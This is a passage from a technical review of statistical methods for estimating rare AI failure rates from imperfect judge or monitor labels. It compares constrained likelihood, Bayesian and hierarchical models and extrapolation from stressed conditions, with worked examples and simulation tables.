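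The method works best if the constraints contain the judge's true error rates, but if each 75% interval has a 25% chance of missing and the two are independent, at least one misses 44% of the time. For the monitor, a central 75% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.25%. The best-fitting rate of 0.1% lies inside it, so the estimated prevalence stays at 0.059%. But if the flag rate is exactly 0.15% and the sensitivity is 85%, the constraint rules out any prevalence above about 0.105%. The joint Bayesian model gives those higher prevalences a probability of about one in five.

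Shen and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of low failure rates. They set the failure rate at 1% and used 10,000 labels from a judge with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate:

| Human labels | Average estimate | Root mean squared error | Same error when counting human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0% | 12.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 2.1% | 9.9 points | 1.4 points |
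| 100 | 1.8% | 7.7 points | 1.0 point |

The last column follows from the binomial formula. When the failure rate was near zero, the constrained method did much worse than ignoring the judge, even though the judge was excellent. Because the average was about 2% and the errors were so large, a few runs must have produced very large overestimates.

The constraints were also wrong in nearly every run. If the human labels contain no failures, the posterior for sensitivity is uniform, and its central 75% interval runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true value of 99%. The interval would include 99% only after the judge had caught at least 13 failures without missing any, but 100 random cases contain one failure on average. A constraint based on almost no data can therefore exclude the true value, although this cannot fully explain the huge errors.

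Shen and colleagues prove that when failures are rare, a wrong constraint on the false positive rate causes far more bias than an equally large error in the sensitivity. For a failure rate of π, the ratio of the two biases is (1 − π)/π, which is about 1,700 for the monitor.

A hard constraint is like a uniform prior over the permitted range, with zero probability everywhere else. If the range is wrong, no amount of data can move the estimate of the error rate outside it. An informative beta prior can favour the same range while leaving other values possible, so strong evidence can still move the estimate outside it. An informative prior normally adds knowledge from outside the data, whereas the constraints used by Shen and colleagues come from the same human labels used to fit the model, so those labels count twice. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover this reuse.

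Feng and colleagues tried constraints that represent outside knowledge. Some required only that the sensitivity be at least 50% and the false positive rate at most 50%. Others kept both rates within a relative 1% to 5% of their true values. The constraints let the test certify more of the acceptable systems, but the authors warn that incorrect constraints could lead it to certify unsafe systems too often. The tight constraints are unrealistic for a monitor, because measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 5% of its value would take about 1.5 million labelled benign conversations. A prior based on the monitor's performance in other products would be less precise but easier to defend.

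| Method | Main assumption | Human labels in simulations | Lowest failure rate above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: adjusted count | Error rates are the same in calibration and deployment | 200 | 5% |
| Chen and colleagues: PPI++ | Labelled cases are a random sample | About 20 to 200 | 10% |
| Feng and colleagues: threshold test | Error rates are the same and the normal approximation holds | 100 | 1%, against a limit of 25% |
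| Shen and colleagues: constrained likelihood | Constraints contain the true error rates | 25 to 100 | 1% |

### Bayesian evaluations

Some Bayesian work on language models leaves out judge errors. The 2025 paper *Don't Pass@k* proposes a replacement for pass@k, a common measure of whether a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. The method assigns each question its own success probability with a uniform prior, updates it using repeated attempts, and averages the results across questions to estimate the model's overall performance with a credible interval. The paper applies the method to competition mathematics, mainly to rank models.

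The prior that works for ranking models can be badly wrong for rare failures. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts ten times each and sees no failures in the 10,000 responses. With a separate uniform prior for every prompt, the posterior mean failure rate for each is 1/12, or 8.3%, and so is the average. The 95% credible interval for that average runs from about 7.9% to 8.8%. Adding more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. A single uniform prior on the overall failure rate would instead give a posterior mean of 0.01%. Rankings don't have this problem, because the separate priors pull every model's score towards 50% in the same way.

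A hierarchical model is a better choice than a fixed prior for each prompt because it estimates how failure rates vary between prompts. *HiBayES*, a 2025 framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits such models to AI evaluations. If most prompts produce no failures, the estimated distribution of failure rates can reflect that low rates are typical. But if there are no failures at all, it is hard to tell from the data whether every prompt has a tiny failure rate or a few unusual prompts have much higher ones, so the results depend heavily on the priors for the average rate and the variation between prompts.

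Bayesian methods can also account for a judge's errors. Shen and colleagues cite versions of prediction-powered inference that use prior information about these errors, and the joint model described earlier can treat a language-model judge like any other classifier. But published tests of Bayesian intervals, including those by Bowyer and colleagues, provide little evidence about coverage near zero.

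### Extrapolating from frequent failures

All these methods try to measure rare failures directly. An alternative is to measure failures under conditions that make them frequent, estimate how the failure rate changes as the conditions become more ordinary, and extrapolate to normal use.

Suppose a developer can vary the conditions in equal steps and tests 2,000 responses at each of the three highest levels:

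| Level | Failures in 2,000 responses | Failure rate | Odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 49 | 2.4% | 1 to 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.25% | 1 to 400 |
| 0 (normal use) | not measured | 0.025% (extrapolated) | 1 to 4,000 |

The odds fall by about a factor of ten at each step, so the developer assumes they will do so once more. Observing ten failures directly at a rate of 0.025% would take about 40,000 responses.

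Extrapolation also makes the judge's false positives less important. At a true failure rate of 20%, a false positive rate of 0.1% adds only 0.08 percentage points to the flag rate. At a true failure rate of 0.025%, the same false positive rate would produce four false positives for every failure. The advantage is smaller at the levels closest to normal use, where people may still need to review the flags.

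The extrapolated estimate depends on an assumption about the shape of the relationship, which takes the place of a prior on the failure rate. The assumption in the example is that the odds keep falling tenfold. If the last step instead reduced them by a factor of three, the true rate would be about 0.08%, and if by a factor of 30, about 0.008%. Measurements at the higher levels can show whether the relationship is regular there, but not whether it continues. The assumption would also fail if the unusual conditions produced different kinds of failures from those in normal use.

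The October 2026 ALE study compared extrapolated estimates with direct measurements at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. This is a much stronger test near zero than the judge-correction papers provide. If the 41 comparisons were independent, a 95% Wilson interval for the share of estimates this close would be 77% to 96%. The comparisons cover only failures common enough to measure directly, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy at rates far below 1 in 100,000.

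When failures are very rare, an estimate can be tolerable even if it is off by a factor of three. For an estimate of 0.001%, that means a true rate between about 0.0003% and 0.003%. To show directly that the rate is below 0.003%, reviewers would need about 100,000 correctly labelled responses with no failures.

Deployment data can separately check an extrapolated estimate. If extrapolation gave a failure rate of 0.3% for the system in the monitoring example, the monitor should have raised about 255 flags from true failures alone. It raised only 150 in total, so either the extrapolation or the monitor's estimated sensitivity would have to be wrong.
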